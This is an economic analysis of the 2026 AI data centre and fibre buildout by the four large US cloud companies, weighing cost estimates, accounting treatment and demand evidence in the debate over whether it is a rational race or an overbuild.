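# Gigawatt Data Centres and Fibre Networks: Rational Race or Overbuild?

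## What the cloud companies are building and what it costs

A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud computing or online services from very large data centres. Four American hyperscalers, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, are building data centres for artificial intelligence at an unprecedented pace and buying large amounts of optical fibre to connect them. Supporters regard this as a rational race for a technology in which scale is an advantage. Critics call it an overbuild because they expect the industry as a whole to end up with more capacity than can earn back its cost at the prices customers will pay.

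Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and cables. In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a tally updated every quarter. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. The quarter's total was 84% of what the four had spent in all of 2024. Their published forecasts for the calendar year, known as guidance, rose a good deal between January and July.

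| Capex forecast for 2026, in billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As of January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 640 or more |
| As of July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| As of October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

The small dip in October came from Microsoft. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the company spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, short of its forecast of more than $50 billion. Microsoft said the shortfall arose because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, as quoted in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). The lower figure is therefore weak evidence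 that demand is fading, though this relies on Microsoft's own explanation.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely, though this is his own guess, not company guidance. Not all of the current total goes to AI. Amazon's cloud arm accounted for $51.1 billion of the group's $78.7 billion, and Microsoft's purchases include ordinary processors for customers running non-AI software.

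### Inside a gigawatt campus

The largest of these projects are gigawatt campuses, sites meant to draw about a billion watts of electricity or more. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant, as Quartz (2026) notes, and would serve around a million American homes. That second comparison comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the launch note for a database in which the research group tracks large sites through satellite images and building permits. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five American sites would pass one gigawatt during 2026:

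- New Carlisle, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic
- Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI
- Microsoft's Fayetteville site, a borderline case
- Meta's Prometheus
- the Abilene, Texas, site of Stargate, the data centre programme of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT

Among the sites it followed, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ran from 1 to 3.6 years.

High-voltage lines carry electricity to substations, where transformers lower the voltage for the campus. Epoch AI assumed that the grid supplies all the power when it modelled the cost of a typical one-gigawatt site. Developers who cannot get a large enough grid connection in time build their own turbines, which adds to the cost. Either way, the site needs battery systems (uninterruptible power supplies) that take over at once when the power is interrupted, and generators that can run for longer. In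 a cost breakdown by the investment research firm Bernstein, published in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total budget, transformers about 5% and the battery systems about 4%.

The companies also need buildings and cooling systems. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and the chillers and cooling towers that remove it are so large that Epoch AI works out a site's power capacity by measuring them from above. Air alone can't cool the newest computers, so builders pipe liquid to them.

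The computers stand in tall cabinets called racks. Nvidia's current top rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. Each rack draws about 220 kilowatts, and a one-gigawatt site can power about 3,557 of them, or a little over 250,000 accelerators. Some of these chips will be used for training, the long computation that creates or improves a model, and others for inference, which means running the finished model for users.

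Three networks connect the machines. One joins the 72 chips in a rack so tightly that software can treat them almost as a single machine. Another links the racks, and a smaller one connects them to storage and the outside world. Bernstein estimates that these networks cost about $1.17 million a rack, or some $4 billion for the campus. Optical fibre runs from the site to other data centres and to the companies' customers.

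### What a gigawatt costs

The most detailed recent estimate is Bernstein's from October 2026, reported by the Chinese financial newswire 财联社 in *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on whose accelerators it uses. The top figure is for Nvidia's Rubin. About $26.8 billion of it is for computing hardware, and the other $12.7 billion covers land and buildings ($4.5 billion), power equipment ($3.2 billion), cooling ($1.8 billion) and other mechanical and electrical work ($3.2 billion).

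Roughly two-thirds of that pays for computers and one-third for everything else. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, found the same split for an older Nvidia rack in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. Installing the rack costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power and cooling, and two-thirds of that is for the rack itself. People often say "the chips" to mean all the computing hardware, but the Rubin accelerators alone, at an estimated $55,000 each, cost about $14 billion per gigawatt, a little over a third of the total.

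Cheaper chips save little on the total cost of a gigawatt site. A rack-scale system of Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, costs $2.69 million, against $7.52 million for a Rubin rack. But each TPU system draws only about 80 kilowatts, so a gigawatt site needs 9,783 of them and costs $39.0 billion in total, half a billion less than with Rubin. This comparison leaves out performance, and two sites with equal power and cost can do very different amounts of AI work.

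Other published figures range more widely. Bloomberg Intelligence put a one-gigawatt data centre in Abilene at more than $30 billion in an October 2026 briefing, according to IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026). A year earlier, Epoch AI gave both $44 billion and about $30 billion in a single note. In *The AI Bullwhip* (2026), the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz put the facility without its computers at $20 billion, well above Bernstein's $12.7 billion.

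Much of the gap comes from different meanings of "gigawatt", which Epoch AI explains can refer to the power of the accelerators, of whole servers, of all the computing equipment, or of the entire site with its cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's $44 billion is for a gigawatt of server power. Its $30 billion is for a gigawatt measured at the whole site, which holds fewer servers because overheads take part of the supply. Bernstein also measures at the site and assumes that racks get about 78% of the power, so its $39.5 billion works out to around $50 billion per gigawatt of rack power. On either basis, Bernstein's 2026 Rubin estimate is $6 billion to $10 billion higher than Epoch AI's typical cost for 2025.

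Memory prices also have a large effect on cost estimates. Bernstein cut its estimate for a Rubin rack by 17% from $9.10 million, which lowers the cost of a gigawatt campus by about $5.6 billion. Part of the cut came from lowering the assumed price of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside each accelerator, from $48 to $30.60 a gigabyte. Another part came from assuming less storage inside the rack and no longer counting external storage. Ordinary memory became more expensive over the same period, and Bernstein's analysts warned that they might soon have to redo the model. Tunguz describes shortages that moved over several years from accelerators to memory, then to ordinary processors and disks, and recently to the buildings, so the date of an estimate matters nearly as much as its method.

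Citing companies in the supply chain, Huang (2026) reports in *Power grids can't keep pace with AI data center boom* that the usual cost models also ignore the power plants, transmission lines and grid works that supply a site, though they count the electricity it consumes. This infrastructure varies greatly between countries and regions.

At Bernstein's price for a Rubin site, the four companies' 2026 budgets would pay for about 18 one-gigawatt campuses. This figure is only a guide to scale, because the budgets also cover warehouses, ordinary servers and early work on sites that will open years from now.

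### How the spending appears in the accounts

A company that buys a server records it as an asset and deducts part of the price from its profit each year over the useful life its accountants have chosen. This yearly charge is called depreciation. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years, and 35% on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. Most of the cost of the 2026 boom will therefore be deducted from reported profits between 2027 and the early 2030s.

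Depreciation also costs more than electricity. In Bernstein's example, spreading the entire $39.5 billion evenly over six years comes to $6.6 billion a year, while power costs about $1.3 billion even at a rather high 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI, which includes financing costs, estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year. That rises to $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, which is why the two camps argue so hard about server lifetimes.

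Because so much of the cost is fixed, the cost of each hour of useful work depends heavily on utilisation, the share of available capacity in use. Powered capacity has electricity and working machines, rented capacity has a customer under contract, and busy capacity is doing calculations at a given moment. A campus can be fully rented and half idle. Epoch AI assumes 71% utilisation, meaning that the computing equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, which is a measure of how busy the machines are. If Bernstein's campus ran at half its full load and its power bill also halved, depreciation would stay the same and each hour of useful work would cost over 80% more.

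Leases complicate the headline capex figures. Hyperscalers rent many buildings from developers, and some computing power from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI computing. Accountants class a lease as a finance lease if it resembles a purchase, typically because it runs for most of the asset's life, and the tenant then books the asset as if it had bought it. An operating lease is an ordinary rental, and the tenant records the rent as a running cost over time. Microsoft (2026) said on its July 2026 earnings call that capital expenditure includes finance leases but not operating leases.

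On the same call Microsoft announced that it would extend the useful life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, which affects how it classifies leases as well as how it calculates depreciation. For example, a hypothetical 15-year lease on a new building covers the building's whole life if that life is 15 years, so it is a finance lease. If the building lasts 25 years, the lease covers only 60% of its life. That is below the 75% threshold American accountants commonly use, so it becomes an operating lease and no longer counts as capex, although the tenant pays the same rent. Hood said that more of Microsoft's future leases would be reclassified this way and that the company's capex forecast for 2026 would therefore be about $175 billion, with its investment plans otherwise unchanged. UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade*, a note sent to clients the next day, described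 the change as an accounting tweak that moves some capital expenditure into operating costs.

Anyone who compares Microsoft's figures from before and after July 2026 will therefore understate the growth in what it is building. The figures still include finance leases, which made up $7.4 billion of the September quarter's $45.2 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call. Amazon's $220 billion forecast is cash capex, whereas Microsoft's includes finance leases, so the $720 to $740 billion total combines slightly different measures.

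The capex total leaves out large commitments. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, for equipment, inventory and energy among other things, and another $152 billion of obligations, largely leases that had not yet begun. Meta has agreed to fund 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data centre projects in Texas and Louisiana, and will rent the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald, who follows these accounts closely, was unsure whether Meta's 20% would show up as capex. Across the market, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count $1.3 trillion of data centre leases signed in the first nine and a half months of 2026. Tenants will pay that over many years, and they include companies besides these four, so one cannot simply add it to the year's capex. But capex alone understates what the industry has promised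 to spend.

### Measuring fibre

Optical fibre is glass thread that carries data as pulses of light. Owners install far more strands than they initially need, because digging the trench costs much more than the extra glass. Strands with no equipment attached are called dark fibre. Lit fibre has equipment at both ends and carries traffic, and the owner can raise its capacity later by changing that equipment.

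The industry measures its networks in route miles, which count the length of the path, and fibre miles, which count the length of every strand along it. A single route mile can therefore hold thousands of fibre miles. In April 2026 the American network owner Zayo announced work on 8,000 route miles containing more than 15 million fibre miles, an average of nearly 1,900 strands per route mile. Its existing network has 19.9 million fibre miles on 148,000 route miles, or about 134 strands per route mile. Only six of the project's routes, totalling some 3,000 miles, are new. The project therefore adds around 2% to Zayo's network in route miles but about 75% in fibre miles, so the choice of unit can make the fibre boom look modest or reckless.

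On the other 5,000 miles or so, Zayo is laying more cable along corridors it already serves. It calls these projects "overbuilds", a telecom term that doesn't imply excess. This report calls such work "added fibre" and uses "overbuild" only in its economic sense.

### Four questions in one argument

People who ask whether this is an overbuild may be asking any of four questions, and they often use evidence about one to answer another.

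Whether each company decided sensibly depends on what it knew and what it stood to lose by waiting. The eventual outcome is weak evidence, since a sensible decision can turn out badly. When a Bernstein analyst asked on the July call how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt, Hood answered that most of the money goes on processors, which have fairly short lead times, so the company can slow its orders when demand changes. Land and buildings, she said, are a smaller part of the cost, and their timing is flexible. On that reasoning, a company can start a building early fairly cheaply and decide later how many chips to put in it. The argument is stronger for a company that can still change its orders than for one that has signed long purchase commitments. Alphabet's commitments stand at $924 billion.

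Whether the industry will have more capacity than it can sell at a profit is a separate question, because it depends on the builders' combined decisions and the resulting price. Owners can fill almost any data centre if they cut prices far enough, so full sites would not rule out overbuilding. Hood's statement that demand exceeds supply describes the capacity of late 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count 60 gigawatts under construction, with more than 24 gigawatts well advanced for delivery in 2027, and customers have yet to show what they will pay for that capacity.

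Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but its shares fell by almost 13% the day after it reported this, the worst trading day in its history. Chittum traces part of the fall to search advertising, which grew by 12% when analysts had expected 15%. Investors were also watching free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, which was negative for three of the four companies that quarter. A share price depends on a company's whole business and on what investors already expected, so a fall is weak evidence of whether a particular campus will be profitable. Likewise, shares can be overpriced even when every data centre is full.

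Society's gain is the hardest of the four to measure, and construction spending is a poor measure of it. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment appeared to add over one percentage point to American growth in early 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imported equipment. They expect the lasting effect to depend on productivity, which shows up much later. The gains and losses can also fall on different people. If investors build too much, computing becomes cheap and its users benefit at the investors' expense. If other electricity customers have to pay for the grid works that Huang describes, a campus can make money for its owner and still leave its neighbours worse off.

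Microsoft could be right to order its processors in 2026 even if it and its rivals together have ordered too many by 2029. In that case, people who bought the companies' shares in between could lose money, while a hospital or a small software firm could still be better off because of the spending.

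## The case for building as fast as possible

The leaders of the four hyperscalers have defended their spending in earnings calls, shareholder letters and interviews. They argue that customers already want more computing than the companies can supply, and that new capacity takes so long to arrange that anyone who waits for certainty will get it too late. They think building too little does more damage than building too much, because growth will eventually use up a surplus. They also say a company that owns its buildings and chips can sell computing for less than one that rents them. The evidence that demand exceeds supply is much stronger than the evidence that a shortage does lasting harm.

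### Customers want more than the companies can supply

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has made the boldest claims about demand. In July he said that even $220 billion of capex would leave Amazon short of capacity in 2026, and probably in 2027 too, and called the demand it already had for 2028 "striking", according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. In October he told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud arm, grew by 39.3% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that customers have booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027.

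Jassy now expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years (Amazon, 2026, *Amazon.com Announces Third Quarter Results*). AWS's revenue is currently running at $184 billion a year, and two years of 40% growth would raise it to about $360 billion. Reaching a trillion in five years would require growth of about 40% every year, while reaching it in ten would require only about 18%.

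Microsoft's Amy Hood said in October that demand still exceeded supply, as she had been telling analysts for several quarters. In July she gave some evidence. She pointed to prices on the spot market, where customers rent computing at short notice, and said that whenever engineers got more work out of existing machines, Microsoft sold the extra capacity within the quarter. This is stronger evidence than a statement about orders, because customers had paid for the capacity.

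Long contracts also support the claim. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. In Amazon's 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that the company was not spending about $200 billion "on a hunch". He cited a commitment of over $100 billion from OpenAI and said customers had already committed to a substantial portion of that year's AWS capex. The value of these contracts depends on whether the AI companies can pay.

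Unsold capacity at current prices would refute the claim. It would show up as falling spot prices, or as slowing cloud growth while new sites keep opening. Slow growth caused by late construction would not count. Requests for capacity are weaker evidence than sales, since customers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need. Jassy wrote in his letter that two large customers each asked to buy all of Amazon's 2026 capacity of Graviton, its own general-purpose processor. Amazon refused, so nobody knows how much they would have used.

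### New capacity takes years to arrange

Jassy writes in his letter that AWS pays for land, power, buildings, chips and networking equipment six to 24 months before it can start billing customers. Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that AWS has planned its capex eight to ten quarters ahead and can see very large deals, some for gigawatts, into 2029. At the building speeds Epoch AI recorded, a company that broke ground in December 2026 would reach a gigawatt between late 2027 and mid-2030.

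These delays also explain the builders' view of free cash flow. When spending grows much faster than revenue, free cash flow falls even if every project eventually pays off. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, compared with $14.8 billion the year before. Jassy argues that the first AWS boom followed the same pattern and that Amazon liked the results. On the October call, which Fitzgerald quotes, he conceded that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but said that Amazon could not postpone the opportunity and that "we can fund this plan."

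Builders can't rely fully on both this argument and Hood's assurance that Microsoft could slow its processor orders if demand fell. If chips arrive quickly enough for Microsoft to do that, nobody needs to order them years ahead. Ordering early makes sense when chips are scarce, but it leaves the company with commitments that it cannot easily cancel.

Rising prices are another reason to order early. Amazon added $20 billion to its 2026 budget in July because memory had become more expensive, according to Fortune (2026), so the 10% increase in spending did not mean 10% more capacity. Falling prices would be a reason to wait. The lead-time argument would fail if a company that ordered late got similar capacity at a similar price. Microsoft has already cut the time between receiving new accelerators and running them by nearly half in its largest regions, which slightly reduces the disadvantage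 of ordering late.

### Running short costs more than overspending

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for building fast in a September 2025 interview (Fortune, 2025). He argued that if superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, became possible in three years, a company that had built on the assumption that it would take five would be "out of position" for what he expects to be the most important technology in history. Misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, he said, but the risk of building too slowly was higher. He made this argument while accepting that AI might well be a bubble, Sherwood News reported.

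The case for building fast depends heavily on the cost of being late, which nobody has measured. Suppose building too much would waste $200 billion, roughly Zuckerberg's figure, and building too slowly would cost $1 trillion in lost business, a number invented for this example. Building fast is then the better bet if the chance of early arrival is above one in six. If being late would cost only $200 billion, the chance has to be above one in two.

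The calculation also assumes that the company survives a bad outcome. Zuckerberg said that Meta was not at risk of going out of business, according to Windows Central. A young company that builds with borrowed money can't assume that. Even Meta is less able to absorb losses than it was then. Its quarterly free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion in a year, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

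For the cloud companies, being late means losing customers. Jassy describes a "flywheel" in which customers keep their applications and data in AWS, run AI close to that data, and then buy more ordinary computing and storage. On this view, a customer who can't get AI capacity may eventually move everything else to a competitor too. Jassy told analysts that Amazon has to invest to keep its lead, according to a Chinese financial news site's account of the call (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

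Some of the executives' own remarks count against the idea that the loss is permanent. On the same call, Jassy said that early leaders never end up as the only choice. He said people had expected Google's TensorFlow, a toolkit for building AI models, to dominate, but that its rival PyTorch is now much bigger. He was promoting Bedrock, AWS's service for running many companies' models, but his point also applies to Zuckerberg's argument. Large customers already split their business between providers. OpenAI has big contracts with both Microsoft and Amazon, and the head of Centroid Systems, a cloud services firm, told Millward's publication, CRN, that about 40% of the firm's new work combines Oracle's cloud with another provider's.

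Meta released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, only in October 2026. Yet more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Muse, its AI agent, in a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Late entry did not shut Meta out, though sign-ups are not revenue. Zuckerberg has also called for legal protection for distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Platformer describes this as a way for Meta to draft off the leading labs. If it works well, catching up is cheap and being late does less harm than he suggested.

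The claim of lasting harm would be wrong if customers who went elsewhere during the shortage came back once capacity opened, or if companies that spent less kept their market share. Microsoft's late delivery of capacity in the September quarter is a small test. If Azure, its cloud platform, sells that capacity as soon as it opens and keeps its existing customers, the delay will have cost Microsoft little more than a few months of revenue.

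The other half of the claim is that a surplus does limited damage. Hood said Microsoft could use spare capacity for its own applications, and that its customers come from many countries and industries. She called the infrastructure "pretty fungible", meaning the same machines can serve different models and customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was already making fungibility central to the company's strategy in October 2025, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. On the July 2026 call he said everyone was reading *1873*, a book whose title is the year a railway boom ended in financial panic. He drew the lessons that a company should have a broad mix of products and customers and "run an efficient railroad". He expected ups and downs, but no reversal of the long-term trend.

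Building as fast as possible works only if demand grows while the machines are still worth using. A building can stand empty for years and remain useful, but accelerators lose value much faster. Large write-offs of idle servers would be evidence against this strategy, as would internal applications that fill machines without earning enough to pay for them.

### Owning chips and buildings lowers the cost

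Jassy says a cloud company that rents capacity from neoclouds earns an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than one that leases data centres long term. AWS, which owns or has long leases on most of its capacity, had a margin of about 39% in the third quarter, so a drop that large would leave about 4%. The 35-point gap is Jassy's estimate, and he has an incentive to make a business model his competitors use look bad.

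Amazon also designs an AI chip called Trainium. According to Jassy's letter, the second version offered about 30% better price-performance (work done per dollar) than comparable GPUs, and the third improves on the second by 30 to 40%. He expects Trainium to save tens of billions of dollars of capex a year at scale. Microsoft says its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the latest other hardware it runs. One of the clearer advantages of size is that designing a chip is a largely fixed cost, so a company that installs a million of them pays much less per chip than one that installs ten thousand.

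Bernstein's cost model doesn't settle the matter, because cheaper chips barely change the price of a gigawatt site and any saving has to come from more useful work per site, which the model does not measure. AWS's operating margin rose from about 35% to 39% over the year, but Microsoft's cloud gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) fell to 65% in the June quarter, partly because of AI investment. Both companies have yet to charge most of the cost of their 2026 servers against profit. If AWS's margin falls sharply when they do, or if customers can rent equivalent computing from neoclouds at the same price, the advantage is smaller than Jassy claims.

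### How the case differs between the four companies

Amazon has the simplest business case, since most of its AI spending is meant to serve outside customers who pay for capacity. It also depends heavily on AWS, which earned $17.8 billion of the group's $28.1 billion operating income in the third quarter. Amazon plans to start selling its Trainium chips for use outside AWS at the end of 2027, which would give it a second way to earn money from them.

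Microsoft also rents out capacity, but its office software gives that capacity a large second use. Its Copilot assistant had 30 million paid seats by July, and the number of customers using Copilot on pay-as-you-go terms grew by more than 75% in the following quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than the leading AI labs. Hood expects free cash flow to stay positive in the year to June 2027, so Microsoft is taking less financial risk than the other three.

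Alphabet, whose cloud arm also rents out capacity, links its spending to its investments in AI. It has signed multiyear agreements for equipment and energy, which probably lock in part of the significant spending increase it expects in 2027. It also sells TPU systems to other companies, and building up stock for those sales contributed to its negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion in the quarter. Alphabet may have a defensive motive too. Growth in search advertising fell from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and Chittum cites fears that AI will eat into that business. If so, Alphabet has to build the replacement even if it is less profitable.

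Meta has the hardest case to make, because it mostly has to earn its return through its own products. "Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said in October, when revenue was up 26%, but that growth came from a business that was already profitable. The company told investors that Muse needs a great deal of computing, that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and that Muse can be profitable once its revenue is large enough. No outside customer has agreed to pay for that capacity in advance. If the cost of running Muse hasn't fallen close to tenfold by October 2027, Meta's case will look much weaker. Meta also rents computing from others, including AWS under a new agreement, so if it ends up with too much capacity, it can let some rentals lapse before its own sites stand idle, provided its contracts allow it.

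### The speakers' interests and who agrees with them

All these executives are defending decisions they have already made, and Jassy is also selling capacity. A customer who hears that capacity will be scarce until 2028 has a reason to sign a long contract now. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay defending Meta's infrastructure spending, the Washington Examiner reported in *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026). Platformer argued that a tech chief executive's first duty in such an essay is to "talk their book", or argue for what they are already invested in. The executives' figures for past quarters deserve more trust than their forecasts. Microsoft's July call opened with the usual warning that actual results could differ materially from its predictions.

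Some outsiders share their conclusion. S&P Global (2026) reported that stock analysts' revised forecasts after Amazon's July results suggested AWS's growth and profits would more than offset the short-term drag from higher spending. In *Prime Time for AWS*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha gave both a bullish and a bearish reading of Amazon's $220 billion plan, basing the bullish one on the company's unusually clear view of future demand. Melissa Otto, who heads research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha unit, expects spending on technology infrastructure across the industry to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, but she said investors still want to know how Meta's spending will produce returns. Stock analysts usually judge one company at a time, so their approval of Amazon's plan doesn't tell us whether all four plans can succeed together.

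Investors can also change their minds quickly. Amazon's shares rose after its July results and fell 7% after its October results, when weak retail sales and the loss of cash worried investors. Its $220 billion plan was the same both times, and AWS was growing faster in October.

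## The case that too much is being built

MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, argues that companies will build more AI data centres than customers can support, as he says they did with railways and internet cables. He agrees that there are too few today, but thinks the shortage is temporary. He also accepts most of what executives say about demand, noting that Anthropic's revenue from AI services rose from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Google's services processed 9.7 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in May 2024 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Once companies had built too much, prices and supply would collapse until the market balanced again. MacCarthy expects this contraction to be large enough to hurt the whole economy, and he doesn't think American policymakers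 have the tools to prevent it.

The figures MacCarthy cites suggest that a surplus is still some way off. Morgan Stanley expects demand for about 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, when 51 gigawatts of new facilities will open. For 2028 it expects demand for 86 gigawatts and only 68 gigawatts of supply. Demand in 2028 would have to be about a fifth below the bank's forecast for new supply to cover it. That is quite possible, since nobody has a good record of forecasting this market, but on these forecasts his argument depends on how companies respond to a shortage, not on any surplus visible in late 2026.

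### Doubts about AI and doubts about the amount

Some sceptics think AI itself is worth much less than its builders believe. An economist's essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, written about three years after ChatGPT's launch, described the United States as betting its economy on reaching human-level AI through ever larger computing infrastructure, and reported growing fears that the bet was going wrong. Ed Zitron is blunter in *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* (2026), published in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. This view has become harder to hold because Anthropic's customers paid it nearly 15 times as much in the first half of 2026 as a year before, which is hard to explain if the product is useless.

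MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue that AI is useful but that existing models are good enough for almost all ordinary business purposes, so the money spent on training bigger ones is largely wasted. They note that companies are moving from expensive models to cheaper open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, and that the Bank of England credits AI with only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of annual productivity growth since early 2024. They also note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. This last point is weaker than it looks, because that revenue is growing fast and spending on Fable 5 is growing with it.

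Most investors and analysts who expect a glut question only the amount of capacity being built and the price it will fetch. Analyst Dave Vellante writes in SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) that the bubble can burst without AI failing, if supply and financial commitments grow faster than the demand that customers will pay for. The research firm Gartner, quoted by MacCarthy and Klaus, expects $7 trillion of infrastructure spending through 2030 and $3.6 trillion of related revenue. A working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, concludes that competition leads the technology giants to build about 50% more than would be efficient, as Hsiao reports in *The AI investment race is building its own bust, BIS paper warns* (2026). Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, has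 mainly accused the hyperscalers of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares the hyperscalers to airlines, according to Fortune, because both have high costs, intense competition and small margins. Marcus is a long-standing critic of large language models, but this argument would hold even if the models were excellent, since airlines have small margins even though people want to fly.

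The financial researchers Wang and Chen (2026) assess the industry's parts separately in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*. They find signs of a bubble in highly valued private AI labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects, but real revenue and high margins at the largest listed infrastructure firms. If they are right, a glut would hurt developers and neoclouds first. It would affect the four hyperscalers through lower rents and through the large customers they share with everyone else.

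### How a shortage becomes a surplus

The sceptics' best argument is about timing, and it applies to any industry in which capacity takes years to build. A shortage pushes up the price of computing, which makes almost any new data centre look profitable, so hyperscalers, neoclouds and property developers all order land, power equipment and chips at about the same time. Very little of this capacity opens for a couple of years. A 2024 commentary in Fortune put the time to develop a new data centre at three to five years. Meanwhile, prices stay high and attract more builders.

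Much of the new capacity comes online at around the same time, and its owners are counting on the same customers. Anthropic, for example, expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CoreWeave's leading customers include Microsoft and Meta, which are also building their own capacity.

Suppose customers want 120 units of computing and the industry can supply 100. Demand has been growing by 70% a year, so builders order enough to bring total capacity to 347 units in two years, which would meet demand if that growth continued. Demand instead grows by 40% a year and reaches 235 units. When the new sites open, utilisation, meaning the share of capacity that is rented, is 68%, even though demand has nearly doubled.

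One year into the example, demand is 168 units and the industry still has only 100, so unmet demand has risen from 20 units to 68. Every executive could truthfully tell investors that the shortage was getting worse. This is why sceptics give little weight to Amy Hood or Andy Jassy saying that demand exceeds supply, since they would expect to hear the same thing a year before a glut.

Most of the harm comes from the delay between ordering a site and opening it. The same forecasting error would leave 82% of capacity rented after a one-year delay, but only 56% after three years. In the best case for builders, all building stops on opening day, and demand growing at 40% a year fills the empty third in about 14 months. But builders also ordered more sites a year into the shortage, still assuming 70% growth, and those would keep utilisation at 68% for another year.

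Prices can fall a long way in the meantime. On Bernstein's figures, electricity is about a sixth of a campus's annual cost, and the rest is depreciation on money already spent. Ignoring staff and interest, an owner with idle machines therefore does better to rent them out at any price above the cost of electricity than to switch them off. Makers of memory chips know this pattern well. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) describes the current memory shortage and raises the risk that the new factories will lead to overcapacity.

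In reality, capacity opens every quarter, so prices should fall more gradually than in the example and give builders some warning. Vellante thinks shortages of memory, power and finished sites are weakening that warning for now, because they delay the point at which buyers have a real choice of supplier.

### Orders that appear more than once

A builder that can't see the whole market has to judge demand from its own queue, and a shortage makes queues unreliable. An AI company that needs 10 units and doubts that any one supplier will deliver might ask three cloud companies for 10 each. Their queues then show 30 units of demand, and 20 of those disappear once one company delivers. Jassy's two customers who each asked for all of Amazon's Graviton processors may have been exaggerating for a similar reason. Electricity companies have the same problem with developers who request power from several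 of them at once.

Forss (2026) says in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment. There is a little direct evidence of over-ordering. Brokers told The Information in early December 2026 that some AI startups were quietly trying to get rid of capacity they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). But startups can also end up with spare servers because they lose customers or switch to smaller models, among other reasons, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of the industry's queue consists of duplicate orders.

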